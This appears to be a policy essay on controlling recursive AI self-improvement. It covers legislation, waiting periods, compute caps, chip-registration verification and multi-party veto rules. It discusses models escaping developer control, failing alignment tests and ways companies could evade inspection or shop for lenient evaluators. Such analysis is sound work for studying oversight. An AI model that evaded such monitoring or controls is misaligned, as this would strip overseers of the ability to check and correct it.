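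The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations to test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. But the Act exempts research and development that happens before a model goes on sale. Its introductory notes also exclude models that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The Act is therefore weakest where recursive self-improvement would happen, because the model most useful for building a successor is usually the company's newest one, which it hasn't released.

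### Regulated firms, as Amodei imagines them

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for a federal law that would apply only to frontier developers. It would have five parts, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
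- Every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety.

A company would still choose when to start. But the government could forbid training and internal use as well as release, which no law described above allows. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and he says obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

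In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week delay in pretraining would gain only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

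These figures are medians from wide distributions, but they agree with the simpler arithmetic of waiting periods, in which the previous model does much of the work during the wait. In *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI as saying that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

The fifth part is the most ambitious and also the vaguest, since Amodei proposes no thresholds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work with Lifland, argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They say companies would continue as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The failures of existing alignment tests support their argument, because an agency that can't tell Hacker-Opus from a released model also can't tell whether safety has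 kept up with capability.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure safety. They would still have to distinguish a chip serving a customer from one running a research agent, and a company would have a strong incentive to hide the difference. A fixed cap also loosens over time. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the same chips support 2.8 times as much research after a year, so the cap would have to shrink by nearly two-thirds a year to hold research steady.

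### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other part of the federal government could suspend one.

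Much of the reaction was hostile. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes comments by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the bill would leave people less protected than they are now. Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin also read the draft as removing state courts' power to halt a dangerous model.

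That power may already be in use. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi mentions that eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked a court to bar the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that they are aligned.

The word "imminent" fits recursive self-improvement particularly badly, because the danger may appear only several generations of models later. A company could truthfully show that its current model was not about to kill anyone, while using that model to build another that might kill people.

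Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive at first. He called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable", gave the company credit for proposing anything, and liked the provisions for keeping auditors on permanently and giving them information. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would let an agency write detailed rules and would give the government stronger emergency powers. The Anthropic draft also requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to hold a licence. Companies would pay the evaluators, so Bullock expects them to compete for business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

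Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered that the draft put the company's June framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He pointed out that a judge could halt internal use, which thezvi agrees is a big improvement on earlier proposals. The damage thresholds came from California law. He also promised to clarify that states could still regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

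Amodei's essay asks for much of what the draft lacked, including state laws that go further. Bullock thinks the draft is the better guide to what Anthropic wants. He proposes testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic's lobbyists support it. Their response would be far more informative than another voluntary pause, because a binding rule would also cover Anthropic's rivals.

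The often-feared danger that incumbents will use regulation to keep out small competitors is minor here. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research, so nearly all the burden falls on the incumbents. Incumbents are more likely to capture the regulator by writing weak standards for themselves and supplying the only experts who understand those standards.

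### A stop order that a president could abuse

Bullock gave one respectable reason for Anthropic to want a high bar for using emergency powers. A president who disliked an AI company could use them to punish it.

The government's use of export controls in June 2026 shows how easily this could happen. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic had to cut off access to two models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended. The Pentagon had banned the company in February. A president with such powers could control a self-improvement loop without owning it, because the threat of a stop order might be enough to make a company obey.

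Yet a slow procedure is dangerous too. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, nearly five months of progress at the present rate would happen while a court took two weeks to decide. thezvi therefore wants the government to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick appeal. To limit abuse, the order could lapse after two weeks unless a judge renewed it, and the government could be allowed to issue it only at the request of an independent technical body. A company stopped by mistake would lose two weeks of revenue, but the harm from wrongly letting a self-improvement loop run might be irreversible.

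### A government project

A state could take over the work. It would have no shareholders to please, it could end the race between companies in its own country, and it could protect the models with soldiers and security clearances.

The Manhattan Project, the obvious precedent for government control, is less encouraging than its admirers suppose. It built the first atomic bombs in such secrecy that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice-president for almost three months. The secrecy kept the project from the voters who were paying for it, but Soviet spies learned a good deal about it, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949.

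A government that builds AI also has to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and Congress split it up in 1974 because these duties conflicted. The conflict would be worse in an AI project, because the people responsible for safety would report to a leader who wanted to finish the system before a rival finished theirs. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against merging the companies' work, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. Merging would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China.

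Several countries could instead share a project. Voting rules could keep any one of them from starting a self-improvement loop alone, and the people of more countries would have some say. But if all the chips were in Texas, the American government could seize them regardless of the voting rules. A shared project would therefore need to divide the hardware as well as the votes, for example by keeping parts of each model in different countries.

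### An international limit

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that 20 other politicians had also signed. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to agree on standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that United Nations members explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

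The appeal has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the appeal doesn't name the thresholds, create the institution or set up a testing regime. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the appeal doesn't call outright for a slowdown. Testing "before deployment" would also miss a self-improvement loop if governments took "deployment" to mean public release.

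The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Most frontier AI comes from the United States and China. The signatories have more influence than their lack of AI companies suggests, because they include the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

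Employees of AI companies have made a more modest request in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. People can sign the letter without agreeing on whether to slow down now, and the preparation takes years either way.

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

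Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, a writer on development, argues in the Mail & Guardian that rival governments and companies are in effect asking the rest of the world to bear the risks of their race. He would ban recursive self-improvement until people can reliably limit the computing power and autonomy it needs.

### How chips could verify a deal

Neither country would keep to a limit for long if it suspected the other of cheating. Verification usually starts with chips, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and running them in large numbers requires buildings and power stations that are hard to hide.

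Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one scheme for monitoring AI training. Governments register every advanced chip as it leaves the factory. From time to time, each chip records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. A company that trains a model declares the run and keeps the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random, check that their fingerprints belong to a declared run, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the records are genuine.

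Inspectors needn't look at many chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 and uses 5,000 of them for a secret run. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 5% chance of being one of the 5,000, so if they check 60, the chance that they find at least one is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 95\%$$

This works only for chips on the register. If the 5,000 are in an undeclared building, inspectors could check every registered chip and find nothing. Intelligence agencies would have to look for the building, and someone would have to track down the millions of chips sold before registration began.

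The scheme would also work better for limiting training than for limiting self-improvement. Inspectors could recognise a forbidden training run by its size. But much AI research consists of small experiments and agents that write code, so inspectors would have to know what an agent was working on to tell whether the research was forbidden.

*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, urges governments to spend more on verification hardware that could support a future deal between the United States and China. This is one of the few proposals here that a government could carry out alone and immediately, and it would be useful whatever limit the two countries eventually chose.

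### Prohibition until proof of safety

Brakel's demand is narrower and more urgent than the ban proposed in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, until researchers have worked out how to do it safely. He also opposes any law that shields the companies from liability.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what they call a "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial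 superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill but that it has little chance of passing.

The bill's definition of superintelligence needs work. The summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this covers models already on sale. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, which is a much higher standard. In the same release, Casar says the bill would also halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". Read strictly, "instead of humans" would limit that part of the ban to something close to full RSI.

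The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, has published the most detailed draft of an international ban. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than $10^{24}$ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took. Training runs above $10^{22}$ calculations would need monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in monitored data centres. People could still use existing models.

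The limit of 16 chips is based on how long they would take to train a model. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ calculations a second and typically runs at 40% of that rate in training. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ calculations and five years to reach $10^{24}$, so a secret stock of that size isn't much of a threat.

A limit on training calculations becomes weaker as training gets more efficient. If efficiency doubled every eight months, $10^{24}$ calculations would achieve after four years what takes $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify. The treaty would gradually lose its effect without this ban, but the ban is also the most troubling part of the proposal, because ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres. Governments would have to watch what researchers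 study and publish, perhaps for decades.

A ban also needs terms for ending it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires "broad scientific consensus", which might never come because no existing test can show that a superintelligence would be safe. People who expected to lose from AI would also have a reason to obstruct that consensus. A ban's drafters could reduce the risk of deadlock by listing in advance the results that would justify relaxing it slightly, such as a method that reliably exposes models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

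### Ordinary uses of AI in research

Dean Ball supports embedded evaluators, audits, reports on worrying incidents, and laws that keep people in real control of AI development worldwide. In Hyperdimensional, he objects to rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as the danger. He fears such rules would hold back biomedicine and weaken the country for little benefit. They could also make AI less safe, because companies use AI to monitor their agents, find security holes and study alignment.

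He is right about badly drafted rules. A law against "AI that contributes to more capable AI" would cover both a spam filter used to clean training data and the agents that repaired Anthropic's ten alignment problems. But a rule can restrict a self-improvement loop without defining it so broadly. A waiting period depends on which model a company uses, so its older models could keep writing code and tuning kernels from the first day. A cap on research computing lets companies choose how to use what they have.

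Some safety research also improves capability, so the exemption for it brings back the problem of definition. An embedded evaluator could settle doubtful cases as they arise, which would probably work better than a longer definition.

### Opening the models to everyone

Supporters of open models would end exclusive access by having companies publish their weights. Rivals would then have the same system, independent researchers could look inside it, and no executive could build a private lead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attempts to keep AI in a few hands create single points of failure, and they would rather make society more resilient.

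Publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone equal power, because running a self-improvement loop still takes a great many chips. Publishing the weights would spread the decision from a few companies to perhaps a few dozen companies and governments. If one of them misused the model, there would be no way to recall it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

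Companies could publish models after a delay, once defenders had used them to find and repair weaknesses. This would spread the benefits and limit any lasting monopoly. Outsiders still wouldn't see the newest models, so companies would need to give some outsiders direct access to them.

### One mistake among many deciders

Even if every developer cared only about the public good, giving the decision to more of them could make things worse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can act on behalf of all, the most optimistic one decides, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

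Suppose a loop is unsafe and each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If one developer decides, the chance of a mistaken start is 20%. If five developers judge independently and any of them can start, the chance is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

With twenty developers, the chance of a mistaken start would be 99%. So merging the developers makes this less likely, but it also gives one organisation all the power.

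Requiring several parties to agree avoids both problems, but it also blocks more safe loops. Suppose each party also has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe loop.

| Rule | Chance of starting an unsafe loop | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of five can start | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of five must agree | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.7% | 26% |
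| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

A simple majority is less likely than a single party to approve an unsafe loop or refuse a safe one. If an unsafe start could be irreversible, while a refused loop can be proposed again next year, giving each party a veto becomes attractive, even though it means many more refusals. A veto also makes abuse harder, because nobody could start a loop without persuading people who have no reason to help them seize power.

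The figures assume that the parties judge independently. Five agencies that answer to the same president count as one decider, and five developers that trust the same flawed test will all make the same mistake. If each party has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe loop, and half of that comes from an error they all share, requiring unanimity still leaves a 10% chance of starting the loop. The parties should therefore use different evaluators and different methods.

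Companies must not be able to shop around for an evaluator. If each of ten evaluators independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model, a company that can try them all has a 65% chance of finding at least one that approves it.

A party, such as a country, could also misuse its veto by blocking every self-improvement loop until the others paid it to agree. Limiting vetoes to a few large decisions, such as letting AI train its successor without human direction, would leave fewer chances to do this and keep ordinary research free of vetoes.

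Vetoes bind only the developers who accept them, so if a sixth developer stays outside and can start by itself, the chance of a mistaken start rises from 0.03% back to 20%. Amodei would respond with domestic rules, controls on chip exports to China, and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

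Any party should be able to stop a self-improvement loop, and all should have to agree before one starts or resumes. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, each permanent member can veto action, so China or the United States could block an order to stop its own project. The American government saw the same problem in 1946, when it proposed an international authority over atomic energy and insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union, which expected the other countries to outvote it, rejected the plan.
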